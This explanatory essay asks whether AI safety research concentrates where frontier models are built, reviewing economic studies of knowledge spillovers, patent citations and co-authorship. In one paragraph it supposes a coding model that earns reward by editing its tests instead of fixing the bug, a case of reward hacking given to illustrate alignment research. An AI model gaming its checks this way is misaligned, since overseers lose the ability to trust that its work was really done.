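# Does AI safety research cluster where frontier AI is developed?

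## The question and the ideas behind it

AI safety research is technical work on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. It covers alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and evaluation, which tests models for dangerous abilities, unwanted behaviour or weak safeguards. Much of this work concerns the most capable models, which few organisations can build. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability, and nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese companies. Their models are used almost everywhere. A deploying region is a country or region that uses frontier models built elsewhere and hosts no frontier developer, which describes most of the world.

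Governments of countries without a frontier developer have to answer for AI systems they did not help build. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) points out that much of the world depends on the US government for access to frontier AI. Some funders still think these countries can help make AI safer. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth about $10 million, lists independent evaluation and neutral verification of agreements among the jobs that countries other than the United States and China could take on. Those jobs need skilled people, and it is unclear whether a country without a frontier developer can find or keep them.

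The title question therefore divides into three. Is AI safety research concentrated near frontier development? If so, does being near a developer cause the research, or do the two just occur in the same places? And can a deploying region build and keep the expertise without a developer of its own? Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Safety researchers might concentrate in San Francisco because the funding is there, in which case a government elsewhere could fund a similar community. Or being near a developer might help a good deal, but a region without one might still build expertise by sending people abroad for a few years.

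### Where frontier models come from

The most widely used count by country is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). For 2025 it lists 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. Companies produced 87 of that year's models, and universities working alone produced one.

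"Notable" is a much broader category than "frontier". The counts come from a database maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model can qualify by having more than 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, the best result to date on a recognised benchmark, or a training cost above $1 million (or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, if that is more). Epoch's staff can also admit a model for its historical importance or at their own discretion, so the database can include models such as weather forecasters. Epoch AI's *Overview* defines frontier models more narrowly, as those among the ten largest by training compute at the time of release. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast from April 2025, used a looser threshold that included any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run, but its median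 was still only 14 to 16 models.

Fewer countries count as frontier AI developers under a narrower definition. Epoch AI also scores models on an index of general capability, and every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Poleg, who charted Epoch AI's data up to August 2026, found that the two countries account for nearly all estimated compute for training frontier models.

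Britain is credited with only one notable model, even though Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, began in London. The reason is how models are assigned to countries. Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country when at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so one model can count for two countries. Google had 12 notable models in 2025, including DeepMind's, and Epoch's capability table lists DeepMind's Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Stanford's British total is very unlikely to include them. Britain therefore ranks near the top of the world or level with Canada, depending on whether models are assigned by where the researchers work or by who owns the laboratory.

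### Four types of region

Across the AI industry, a firm's headquarters and its work can be in different territories, and *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) counts the two separately. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Companies headquartered in Vietnam hold one, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. Neither hosting a headquarters nor hosting the work gives a government control by itself. For safety research, the place of work probably matters more than the location of headquarters, because researchers meet colleagues and change jobs where they live, but people at headquarters decide who may see an unreleased model.

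Countries fall into four types based on both criteria and how far their best models lag. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reported the lag figures below, which come from Microsoft's ranking of each country's best model.

| Type of region | Example | Notable models in 2025 (Stanford HAI) | Months behind the frontier (Campus Technology) |
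|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of a leading developer | United States | 50 | 0 |
| | China | 30 | 5.3 |
| Large research arm of a foreign-owned developer | United Kingdom | 1 | 7.7 |
| Own developer, behind the frontier | South Korea | 5 | 5.9 |
| | France | 1 | 7.0 |
| | Canada | 1 | 7.8 |
| Deployment only | UAE, Singapore | not listed | no model in the top 200 |

China's place in the top group is open to dispute. On Epoch's index it has not reached the frontier since 2023, and by Microsoft's measure South Korea's best model is less than a month behind China's. China differs from South Korea in volume, with six times as many notable models and most of the frontier training compute outside the United States.

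Britain is an informative case, though an awkward one. A frontier developer's staff work there, but its owner is foreign and could move the work elsewhere. In August 2026 *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Google was concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View, though the company maintained that London remained an important hub. In November Google announced plans to buy another building in King's Cross (Alessi, 2026, *We’re expanding our London home in King's Cross*). *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI taking record amounts of office space, to the discomfort of local start-ups. Britain also has the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, so British success in safety research would not show that a country with no developer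 could do the same.

France, Canada and South Korea have their own AI developers, which are some months behind the leaders. Researchers there can work close to large training runs, though not the newest ones, and governments can more easily question a developer under local law than one overseas.

Places that deploy frontier AI without developing it can still use AI very heavily. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that just seven countries had models in the world's top 200 (Israel is the one missing from the table). The countries with the highest rates of use, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, were not among them. Microsoft measures use as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the period, estimated from its own usage data with corrections for market share and internet access. In the first quarter of 2026, the share was 70.1% in the Emirates and 63.4%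 in Singapore, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). By the second quarter, it was 73.3% and 64.3%, compared with 18.8% for the world, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). These places don't necessarily lack technical talent either. Stanford HAI found that Switzerland and Singapore have more AI researchers and developers per head than any other country. General AI skill can evidently cluster in places without a frontier developer. Whether the same is true of skill in alignment and evaluation is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on what that work requires.

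### What safety researchers do all day

A model that learns to program by trial and error, earning a reward each time its code passes a set of automatic tests, may learn to edit the tests instead of fixing the bug, since both earn the reward. An alignment researcher would first reproduce the cheating, then change the reward or the training examples, retrain the model, and check on new tasks whether it now fixes bugs or cheats in a subtler way. This work requires the model's weights (its trained parameters) and enough computing power to retrain it. Someone outside a frontier developer can do it on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and inspect. But whether the remedy also works on a stronger closed model is a guess until someone with access to that model tries it.

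Evaluators can test a model without having its weights. To find out whether a model can hack, for example, an evaluator builds a simulated company network, gives the model a foothold on one machine and a goal on another, and records how far it gets without help over many attempts. Evaluators do need permission to use the model, preferably before release and with its safeguards switched off, and enough experience to tell a real inability from a refusal, a badly written instruction or a fault in the test software. An inexperienced team can easily report that a model is harmless because the team failed to bring out its full abilities.

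These people publish some of what they know in papers and code, but much of it stays unpublished. In 2025, for example, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's sample. The case for expecting safety research to cluster rests largely on this unpublished knowledge and on an argument much older than computing.

### Marshall's three causes

Economists use "agglomeration" for the gathering of similar firms, workers or researchers in one place, and for the advantages they gain from it. The English economist Alfred Marshall gave the classic account in *Principles of Economics* (1890), with examples including Sheffield cutlery and straw plaiting in Bedfordshire. An industry may settle somewhere for reasons that have little to do with the trade itself, such as a nearby mine or a royal court with money to spend. Once there, it tends to stay, and Marshall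 gave three reasons why.

One of Marshall's reasons is a shared labour market. Employers go where they can choose among workers with a special skill, and those workers go where several employers want it. An isolated factory struggles to find skilled workers, and a worker who loses a job there struggles to find another. A lone government testing office in a deploying region has the same problem. An evaluator who falls out with the director must change profession or emigrate, and one who foresees this may never apply. If Marshall's reasoning holds, a region without a developer will train specialists and lose them. Having several employers would address this, but they could be universities, testing companies and public bodies as well as frontier developers.

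The second reason is shared suppliers. Where many small firms do the same work, specialist suppliers emerge to serve them, and expensive machinery pays for itself because it is in constant use. In AI safety, the expensive machinery is computing power, which a researcher in Nairobi can rent from a data centre in Oregon. A region without a developer should therefore lose little, except when research requires an unreleased model, which only its developer can supply. Living near the developer does not entitle researchers to use the model, though it may help them get to know the people who decide who can.

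The third reason for clustering is knowledge spillovers. Marshall wrote that in an industrial district the secrets of the trade are "as it were in the air", and that children pick them up without noticing and one person's new idea soon becomes the start of somebody else's. The modern term, localised knowledge spillover, means useful knowledge that passes to others without full payment and reaches people nearby more readily than people far away. If such spillovers dominate in AI safety, a deploying region will hear of new problems and methods late, and will miss the ones that nobody writes down. Money would then help less than it does with a thin labour market, because salaries can't buy the knowledge that people pick up by overhearing conversations.

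Marshall thought better communications could both strengthen and weaken these districts. Cheaper transport lets each place buy more from a distance, which concentrates production further. Cheaper travel disperses production by letting skilled workers move closer to their customers. By Marshall's time, English mechanics had taught people in much of the world to use and even build English machinery. Both forces have counterparts in AI. A country that can use an American model over the internet has less reason to train its own, while a researcher who comes home after some years at a frontier developer resembles the travelling mechanics.

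### Knowledge that stays put and knowledge that travels

How much a region loses by being far from frontier AI development depends on how much of the relevant knowledge is tacit, meaning that it is hard to write down and people learn it by working with those who have it. For example, a sense for when a test result looks wrong is harder to share at a distance than a published benchmark.

Gaspar and Osawa (2025), in *Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography*, turn this contrast into a single number. They write *b* for the share of all knowledge spillovers that occur within a region:

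*b* = spillovers within the region ÷ total spillovers

When *b* exceeds one half, local spillovers dominate. They read the empirical literature as showing that tacit know-how and incremental improvements raise *b*, while publication, migration of researchers and joint projects between regions lower it. They then model two regions between which researchers can move, and ask what happens as trade between the regions becomes freer. With *b* above one half, researchers concentrate more and more in one region, because they would lose too much knowledge by leaving. With *b* below one half, they may gather at first and later spread out, because a researcher in the smaller region can draw on all the knowledge in the larger one and faces less competition for the next discovery.

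The model fits AI safety only partly. Its two regions start out alike, whereas California develops frontier AI and a deploying region does not. It also has no equivalent of a company that restricts access to its best product. It still shows that concentration need not be permanent and that the outcome can depend on the kind of knowledge involved. Evaluation seems to have moved towards lower values of *b* wherever test suites and software are public, but *b* is probably still close to one for knowledge of how a particular developer's newest AI model misbehaves in training.

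Distance is one obstacle to the spread of knowledge, and another is that people in a region may be unable to use what is published. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines its title term as the ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. In their account, this ability depends mainly on what an organisation already knows. They cite evidence that firms with their own research programmes make better use of other people's results, so doing research produces findings and also helps a firm follow work done elsewhere. They also point to students who learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew Pascal.

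Cohen and Levinthal drew two further conclusions, both discouraging for latecomers. First, absorptive capacity is difficult to buy, whether by hiring people, using consultants or taking over another firm, because an expert's usefulness depends largely on knowing one organisation's habits and needs. Second, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, because it no longer recognises the signs that it should return, and each year away makes it harder to catch up. They call this lockout.

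For a region without a developer, this theory is more demanding than Marshall's but also more hopeful. People there will learn very little from imported models and papers unless they do related research themselves. A ministry that waits for the technology to settle before hiring anyone risks being unable to judge whom to hire. The theory is more hopeful because people can do this research without a frontier developer nearby. A team could build capacity by working on open-weight models and later apply it to closed ones.

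Cohen and Levinthal wrote about firms, and their theory may not fully apply to countries. A country has no single research budget, and its experts can change employers without leaving. Cohen and Levinthal were doubtful about buying expertise because some knowledge is specific to one firm's products and routines. But an evaluator who moves from a developer in San Francisco to an institute in Singapore brings skills that apply to the same American models, so hiring from outside may well work better for a region than for a firm. They also say that doing one's own research adds nothing to absorptive capacity where outsiders can use new knowledge without special training. If evaluation comes to mean running standard software and reading off a score, latecomers will be at less of a disadvantage.

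### Clustering without spillovers

Finding safety researchers and frontier developers in the same few cities would not be enough to show that the researchers learn from the developers. If money alone determined the size of both groups, a city with ten times the money would have ten times as many of each, and the two distributions would match perfectly even if the groups had never exchanged ideas.

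Money could plausibly explain the clustering. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, and $218 billion of it went to California, according to The Next Web (2026). A region with that much capital will have both AI developers and newly rich people who give to research charities. Universities are another possible explanation, because a strong computer science department supplies graduates to all kinds of nearby employers. Restrictive visa rules would also shrink both safety teams and product teams. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI.

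High pay at a frontier developer draws people with the right skills to a city, and some of them may go on to safety work. But it can also make them too expensive for a public institute or a charity to hire. The squeeze on London's start-ups that Constantin describes could affect independent safety groups too. Having a developer nearby may therefore enlarge the local pool of talent while shrinking the part of it that works independently of the developers.

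Some of the overlap also comes from counting safety researchers employed by frontier developers, who work in the developers' offices. Including them would make safety research look clustered even if every researcher outside the companies lived somewhere else. The more informative group is therefore researchers at universities, charities and public bodies, who could in principle work anywhere.

King's Cross shows how hard it can be to tell why firms cluster, even in a single case. Сизов (2026) reports in *Один з провідних світових ШІ центрів виник в Лондоні* that DeepMind moved there in 2016 and a stream of AI start-ups followed. Founders say they want to be near the concentration of talent, which might mean Marshall's labour market or his ideas in the air. But University College London is nearby, Cambridge is 45 minutes away by train and Paris about two hours, and a developer had rebuilt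 the whole district. Any of these reasons might have drawn the start-ups, and some might have drawn DeepMind too.

A government's best policy depends on which explanation is right. If funding is the main cause, a region that deploys frontier AI but does not develop it can fund safety research itself. If the problem is a thin labour market, the region needs several employers, and relying on one institute is a risk. If universities matter most, the region can succeed but will have to wait for students to graduate. The lack of a local developer is a handicap in its own right only if local spillovers dominate, and in that case the sensible response is to place people in the existing clusters and later bring them back.

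Economists have long had trouble telling these causes apart. Balsmeier, Fleming and Lück (2023) observe in *Isolating Personal Knowledge Spillovers* that Marshall's three causes predict much the same visible result, so the existence of a cluster doesn't show which of them produced it. They quote the economist Paul Krugman's 1991 objection that spillovers in particular cannot be measured, because knowledge flows are invisible and "leave no paper trail". Other economists answered that inventors do leave a trail when their patents cite earlier ones, and those citations come disproportionately from nearby.

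## What patents, papers and co-authorship show about distance

A patent cites earlier related inventions and lists the towns where its inventors live. In *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (1992), Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson used this information to devise a test for local spillovers. They published the final version in 1993, and economists still use and debate the test.

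Many citations of a Stanford semiconductor patent may come from Silicon Valley simply because so many semiconductor engineers live there. Counting the citations from a patent's own city therefore can't show whether living nearby gives anyone an advantage. Jaffe and colleagues also needed to estimate how many local citations there would be if it didn't.

### Matching each citation to a control

They started with patents that American universities had applied for in 1975 and 1980, and added company patents from the same years and technical classes. By the end of 1989, about 10,000 later patents had cited these. They matched each citing patent with a control patent from the same technical class and application year, with the closest available grant date, that did not cite the original. They assigned every patent to the metropolitan area where the largest number of its inventors lived, then counted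 how often the citing patents and the controls came from the same area as the original. They excluded citations between patents owned by the same organisation, because an organisation building on its own work is not learning from its neighbours.

For university patents from 1980, the comparison came out like this:

| Same place as the cited patent | Citing patents | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 69.3% | 58.5% |
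| State | 10.5% | 4.1% |
| Metropolitan area | 6.9% | 1.1% |

Out of 1,000 citing patents, 69 came from the same metropolitan area as the patent they cited, compared with 11 out of 1,000 controls. A citing patent was therefore about six times as likely as its control to be local. The concentration of an industry in one place can account for 11 of the 69, and the other 58 are the evidence for local spillovers.

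About 93% of the citing patents came from outside the metropolitan area, so most of the knowledge that can be traced through patent citations had travelled beyond it. But foreign inventors produced only 30.7% of the citing patents, compared with 41.5% of the controls, so they cited American university inventions about a quarter less than their share of work in those fields would predict.

Jaffe and colleagues also expected the local advantage to fade as an invention became widely known. It did fade for the 1975 patents, though slowly. They estimated that 4.8% of citations came from the same metropolitan area in the first year or so, and 3.7% after ten years. The advantage did not fade for the 1980 patents, perhaps because nine years of citations were too few to reveal it.

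### How similar a control has to be

Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005), in *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*, objected that the controls were not similar enough. The original study had matched patents within about 400 broad classes, such as "Robots". A patent on a surgical robot that cited another could therefore have a welding robot patent as its control. If makers of surgical robots gather in one city and makers of welding robots in another, the citing patent will look unusually local even if nobody has learned anything from a neighbour. Thompson and Fox-Kean drew their controls from much finer subclasses and also required each control to share a subclass with the cited patent. The effect then vanished for states and metropolitan areas but remained at the national level.

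Strict matching leaves fewer patents to compare. Thompson and Fox-Kean had 2,122 controls for their main result, and Henderson, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005) raised the sample size as a problem in a reply in the same journal issue, *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*. Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, ran the strict test on 44,016 patents from all of 1976, whereas Thompson and Fox-Kean had used only January. They found that 8.1% of citing patents matched the metropolitan area of the patent they cited, against 7.3% of controls, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Thompson and Fox-Kean's criticism therefore holds up in a far larger sample for patents of that period.

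Thompson, one of the two critics, soon found local effects with a different method. Some of a patent's citations come from its inventors and the rest from the official who examines it. In *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, Thompson (2006) compared the two within the same patent, which removes the need for a control. American inventors' own citations were 25% more likely than the examiners' to match the citing patent's state or metropolitan area. Inventors evidently knew more about nearby work than one would expect from an examiner's search of the records.

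A test that checks only whether two patents come from the same metropolitan area treats New Haven as no closer to Boston than Los Angeles is. In *Localized knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, Murata, Nakajima and colleagues (2011) instead measured the distance between inventors' towns. For each technology class, they tested whether actual citations covered shorter distances than hypothetical ones drawn at random from the citing patents and their controls.

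With broad matching, over 70% of 384 technology classes had unusually local citations. With fine matching, about a third of 360 classes did, mostly at distances under 200 km. In more than a tenth of the classes, citations were more spread out than chance would predict. These opposite patterns can cancel out, so a test that pools all technologies, as Thompson and Fox-Kean's did, can find no localization. The journal version, *Localized Knowledge Spillovers and Patent Citations* (2014), makes the stronger claim that most classes have unusually local citations unless imperfect matching has introduced an extremely large bias.

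The local effect also reappears when researchers draw boundaries around actual research sites. In *Localized Knowledge Spillovers*, Buzard, Carlino and colleagues (2019) mapped clusters of corporate research laboratories in California and the northeastern United States. Citing patents were two to four times as likely as control patents to come from the cited patent's cluster in the northeast, and about twice as likely in California. The effect was strongest within five miles and persisted under Thompson and Fox-Kean's stricter matching. If AI safety resembles these industries, an institute on the far side of a metropolitan area from a frontier developer may miss some of the benefit.

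### Citations that cannot record learning

All this work treats a citation as a sign that one inventor learned from another. *Reversed Citations and the Localization of Knowledge Spillovers* (Arora, Belenzon and Lee, 2017) tests that assumption on citations that are very unlikely to have arisen in this way. In one example, a patent from December 2011 cites an invention from June 2010 that remained secret until September 2012, so the later inventors could not have read the earlier patent while they worked. Such citations arise because the patent office takes years to process an application, and related patents become public in the meantime. Among 2.1 million citations between American inventors, 25% were of this type, and in another 4% the cited invention was the newer of the two. Arora and colleagues call both types reversed citations.

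Their argument needs only a little algebra. A patent may cite another because it builds on it, or because the two are merely related, for instance through shared background knowledge. Write *π* for the probability that one patent builds on another and *θ* for the probability that they are merely related, with *n* for inventors who are near each other and *f* for those far apart. Let *α* and *β* be the chances that each kind of link leads to a citation. Being near then raises the probability of a citation by these amounts:

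ordinary citations: *α*(*π*ₙ − *π*f) + *β*(*θ*ₙ − *θ*f)

reversed citations: *β*(*θ*ₙ − *θ*f)

The first term drops out for reversed citations because nobody can build on an invention they don't know about. If inventors learn more from inventions made nearby, ordinary citations should be more local than reversed ones.

Arora and colleagues found that the two patents were within 50 miles of each other in 39% of reversed citations, against 26% of ordinary ones. The result held when they removed companies' citations of their own patents, which were more common among reversed citations and could reflect colleagues hearing about an invention before it became public. It also held when they looked only at cases where the cited invention was the newer one.

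They conclude that patent citations are a poor way to detect whether knowledge spreads evenly across the map, not that it does. Inventors in one place may draw on a common stock of local know-how, much as Marshall described, without studying one another's patents. Or they may work on similar problems because similar firms employ them. The distinction matters to a deploying region, whose researchers can read a patent or paper from anywhere but cannot pick up tacit knowledge that way.

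### Whether distance is losing force

Kwon and colleagues checked whether email, online archives and cheap flights had made these findings obsolete. They applied the strict test to American patents granted in 1976, 1986, 1996 and 2006, and followed the citations to each group for about ten years. The unexplained share in the table is the gap between citing patents and controls as a percentage of the figure for citing patents. For 2006 it is (14.06 − 9.35) ÷ 14.06, or 33.5%.

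| Year of cited patents | Citing patents from same metropolitan area | Controls from same metropolitan area | Unexplained share, metropolitan area | Unexplained share, country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 8.07% | 7.34% | 9.0% | 7.6% |
| 1986 | 8.71% | 5.92% | 32.0% | 17.9% |
| 1996 | 11.88% | 8.06% | 32.2% | 24.5% |
| 2006 | 14.06% | 9.35% | 33.5% | 25.5% |

Kwon and colleagues conclude that local effects have grown, and by this measure the effect of distance has certainly not weakened. But almost all of the rise in the metropolitan share came between the 1976 and 1986 groups, before the web was widely used. The metropolitan share barely changed after that, while the country-level share kept rising for another decade.

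California accounts for much of the change. Among patents citing Californian inventions from 2006, 36.5% were also Californian, compared with 23.1% of controls. For New York, the citing patents were slightly less local than the controls. The growth also appears in the rest of the country, on a smaller scale. Several frontier developers are based in California, so AI safety may be developing in the American state where local effects on innovation are unusually large.

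For a deploying region, the national figures matter more than the metropolitan ones. Of the patents citing American inventions from 2006, 22% came from abroad, compared with 42% of the controls. Inventors in other countries cited those inventions about half as often as their activity in the same narrow fields would suggest. This national effect appears in both the original study and Thompson and Fox-Kean's, and it is the least disputed result in the debate. Arora and colleagues studied only inventors living in the United States, so they could not test whether reversed citations are also less common across borders.

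Evidence from published research suggests the opposite. Kim, Morse and Zingales, cited by Kwon and colleagues, studied economics and finance articles from 1970 to 2001 and found that the benefit of having colleagues at a top American university declined. Safety researchers also publish openly, so their field may behave more like economics than like the industries that patent. Evidence from AI itself should be a better guide than either.

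### Distance in AI research and hiring

*Proximity Matters* (Toobaee, Schiffauerova and Ebadi, 2024) uses 45,738 AI publications from 2001 to 2019 to estimate the chance that two active researchers would publish together in the next two years. With other factors equal, 10% more distance reduced that chance by 3–7%, and working in different countries reduced it by about 30%. Similar research interests predicted collaboration better than distance did.

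Having co-authors in common also helped researchers collaborate, most of all when they were far apart. This is encouraging for a region trying to join the field from outside, because each collaboration abroad makes the next one easier to arrange. A researcher in Jakarta who has published with people in Berkeley can introduce them to the rest of the Jakarta laboratory.

Their estimate of the effect of distance probably overstates what remote researchers lose, because they did not account for whether two authors worked at the same institution. In their Canadian data, three-quarters of collaborations were between people less than 7 km apart, and many of them must have shared a building and a supervisor. Researchers write papers with the colleagues they were hired to work with, whether or not distance is a barrier to anyone else. This objection applies less to the national effect, because the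 model already accounts for distance, but it still applies in part because colleagues at one institution are nearly always in the same country.

Job advertisements show demand for AI skills that don't lead to papers. In *Is Distance from Innovation a Barrier to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence?*, Hunt, Cockburn and Bessen (2024) divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which people travel to work. They labelled a zone a hotspot if its researchers had produced at least 1,000 AI papers and patents before 2007, then used 200 million online job advertisements to track demand for AI skills until 2019. Growth in AI jobs as a share of vacancies was 17% lower for every additional 200 km between a zone and its nearest hotspot.

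The slowdown was clearest in jobs that require expertise, such as research and software development that adapts AI to new purposes. For those developers, job growth fell by 27% for every 200 km of distance. The evidence that distance slowed jobs that simply use AI was mixed, which fits the heavy use of imported AI in the Emirates and Singapore. A country can import a finished AI product quickly and still be slow to acquire people who can analyze how it works.

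Hunt and colleagues also found that distance from a hotspot of AI papers mattered two to four times as much as distance from a hotspot of AI patents. Anyone could read most of those papers, but open publication did not remove the disadvantage of being far away. The distant zones probably lacked the people who wrote the papers and the students they trained.

The paper explains only part of the effect of distance. Longer travel times and different time zones made no difference after accounting for distance, which suggests that difficulty meeting or calling was not the main obstacle. State borders explained 20% of the effect. Americans are three times as likely to move to a county in their own state as to an equally distant one in another state, so a border may keep AI workers from leaving a hotspot. However, the border effect remained after accounting for recorded migration. The paper attributes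 this to coarse migration data. If borders between American states matter this much, national borders with visa rules probably matter more.

### Partnerships between Chinese regions

A government without a frontier developer can pay for joint research to help offset its country's distance from California. *The network advantage* (Barabuffi, Cricchio and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such links achieve within China, using 176,441 AI papers from 26 provincial-level regions between 2006 and 2020. Over that period, the share of papers with authors in more than one region rose from 21% to nearly 28%.

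Their model relates a region's AI patents per head to those of its research partners, giving more weight to partners with whom it writes more papers. The overall spillover effect was 0.0521, so if all of a region's partners produced 10% more AI patents per head, the region would produce about 0.5% more, before any feedback between them. Because strong regions tend to choose strong partners, the researchers first predicted which regions would collaborate, partly from the number of elite universities founded before 1966, and then used the unpredicted part to correct for this choice.

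They also found that the benefit rose with the share of a region's high-tech research done by private Chinese firms, but did not change detectably with the share done by state-owned or foreign firms. They conclude that almost all the gains go to regions where private firms dominate, because such firms have the incentive to look for distant science and the capacity to use it. If so, subsidies for partnerships may widen the gap between regions.

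The estimates support that conclusion less firmly than the authors' wording suggests. Their equation for the benefit is:

spillover effect = 0.0741 + 0.1131 × ln(private share)

The effect is 0.062 when the private share is 90%, zero at 52%, and −0.074 at 27%, which is roughly the typical share in the data. Taken literally, these estimates mean that the typical region lost from its partners' success, which is hard to reconcile with the positive overall effect in the simpler model. According to the descriptive statistics, state-owned firms never accounted for more than about 13% of high-tech research in any region and year, so they dominated no region in the data. The private share was generally higher where AI patenting was lower, although this correlation mixes differences between regions with changes over time. If regions with little patenting gained most from partnerships, the gaps between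 regions would narrow.

The finding that partnerships help a little on average is therefore more reliable than the finding about who benefits. Even the average may not apply to a deploying region, because Chinese provinces share a government, a written language and a labour market, and some of them host AI developers. Barabuffi and colleagues also left out all five of China's autonomous regions, including Tibet and Xinjiang, for lack of data on firm ownership.

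Still, their explanation for the uneven gains is plausible. If it is right, a country whose plan for AI safety consists of joint projects with Berkeley or London also needs an organisation at home that has a use for the results. In patenting, that is usually a company with a product to sell. Safety research has fewer obvious users, but a regulator might need it to decide whether hospitals may use a model, or a bank might need it to test a model before deploying it. Without such an organisation, a partnership may produce joint papers while the practical skill stays with the foreign partner. The Chinese data can't show whether a public body would fill this role as well as a private firm, because patents are the only measure of success.

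### What the records leave out for AI safety

Patents cover very little of what safety researchers do. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that inventors cannot patent much research output, especially from basic research, and at the time this included algorithms and computer programs. A researcher who devises a test for deceptive behaviour generally wants every developer to use it, so has little reason to patent it. The long dispute over patent citations thus concerns industries with commercial reasons to prevent copying. Knowledge may travel more freely in a field whose researchers share their methods.

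Papers are closer to the subject, but Toobaee and colleagues selected theirs by searching for "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "deep learning", so a paper on evaluating dangerous abilities counts the same as one on recognising crop diseases. Their data and those of Hunt and colleagues end in 2019, before most of today's evaluation work existed. A list of authors also doesn't show what each of them learned. Two people may share a paper after one exchange of emails, and an evaluator may spend a year beside an experienced team without publishing anything.

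These studies also don't include any technology whose owner decides, person by person, who may examine it, as frontier developers do with unreleased models. A distant inventor could read a patent once it became public, and could often buy the product. The studies' estimates of the effect of distance therefore leave out restricted access, which may be the largest obstacle for a deploying region.

None of these comparisons can fully separate the effect of a place from the qualities of the people who choose to live there. Ambitious researchers move to clusters and would probably have found good collaborators anywhere. Matching patents by subject does not control for the talent of their inventors. To isolate the effect of proximity, economists have looked for chance events that create or break contacts, such as the unexpected death of an inventor.

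## Natural experiments and measured meetings

An inventor's death removes them from a neighbourhood, usually for reasons unrelated to the local economy. Balsmeier and colleagues collected 1,621 American patents applied for between 1976 and 2005. On each patent, exactly one inventor had died between the application and the grant, and all the surviving co-inventors lived in other cities.

Suppose the inventor who died lived in Stanford and a surviving co-inventor lives in Berkeley. If knowledge spreads through personal contact, citations from around Stanford should fall relative to citations from around Berkeley. Both groups cite the same patent, so nothing about the invention can explain the difference, and the method needs none of the matched controls that economists had argued over for so long. The model for the citations that come from within a given radius of each inventor's home is:

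expected citations = exp(*α* + *β* × deceased + patent effect)

"Deceased" is 1 for the inventor who died and 0 for the others, and the patent effect controls for everything the co-inventors share. For a radius of 20 miles, *β* is −0.299, so the area around the deceased supplied 25.8% fewer citations (1 − e^(−0.299)) than the areas around the survivors. The table converts the other estimates the same way.

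| Radius around each inventor | Fewer citations near the deceased, all patents | Fewer citations, nearest survivor at least 500 miles away |
|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | 21.8% | 75.1% |
| 20 miles | 25.8% | 70.6% |
| 50 miles | 6.9% | 55.2% |
| 100 miles | 1.6% | 45.3% |
| 150 miles | 3.1% | 40.1% |

Across all patents, the effect is indistinguishable from zero beyond 60 miles. Part of this decline comes from the study design, because the typical co-inventor lived only 25 miles from the deceased, and two circles with a radius of 100 miles and centres 25 miles apart mostly overlap. The last column avoids this problem and still shows a loss at 150 miles. However, each circle includes the smaller ones, so losses at shorter distances may account for much of the loss at 150 miles.

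The effect is large locally but small overall. Only 19% of citations came from within 20 miles of an inventor, so a death reduced a patent's total citations by about 5% (0.258 × 19%). Still, people nearby made less use of a patent after its inventor died, even though patents are public.

Inventors who died were older on average than their co-inventors, but the result was almost the same for the 722 patents whose deceased inventor was 60 or younger. A harder problem is that Balsmeier and colleagues removed citations by the patent's own inventors but not those by others at the same company, so the loss could partly reflect a laboratory winding down after losing a leading member. The result also held for citations patent examiners added, which suggests that less related work was going on near the deceased, but a shrinking laboratory would have the same effect.

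Death also cuts off contact more completely than emigration does. A researcher who leaves Nairobi for San Francisco can still answer emails from Nairobi, and Balsmeier and colleagues expect the local loss to be smaller than after a death.

### Phones in Silicon Valley

Economists can also measure contact directly. Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, used smartphone location data from September 2016 to November 2017 to follow about 51,500 people who worked for patenting firms within 50 miles of Stanford University. They divided the area into squares about 150 metres wide and counted a meeting whenever workers from two different buildings spent at least ten minutes in the same square during the same half hour. Three people from one firm and two from another in the same coffee shop count as six meetings, whether or not anyone speaks. To allow for gaps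 in the phone data, they divided the meetings between two firms by the number that could have occurred given when the phones were reporting:

meeting probability = observed meetings ÷ potential meetings

Firms whose workers met more often also cited each other more often in later patent applications. This alone is weak evidence that meetings lead to citations, because an engineer who is already interested in a patent may arrange to meet its inventor.

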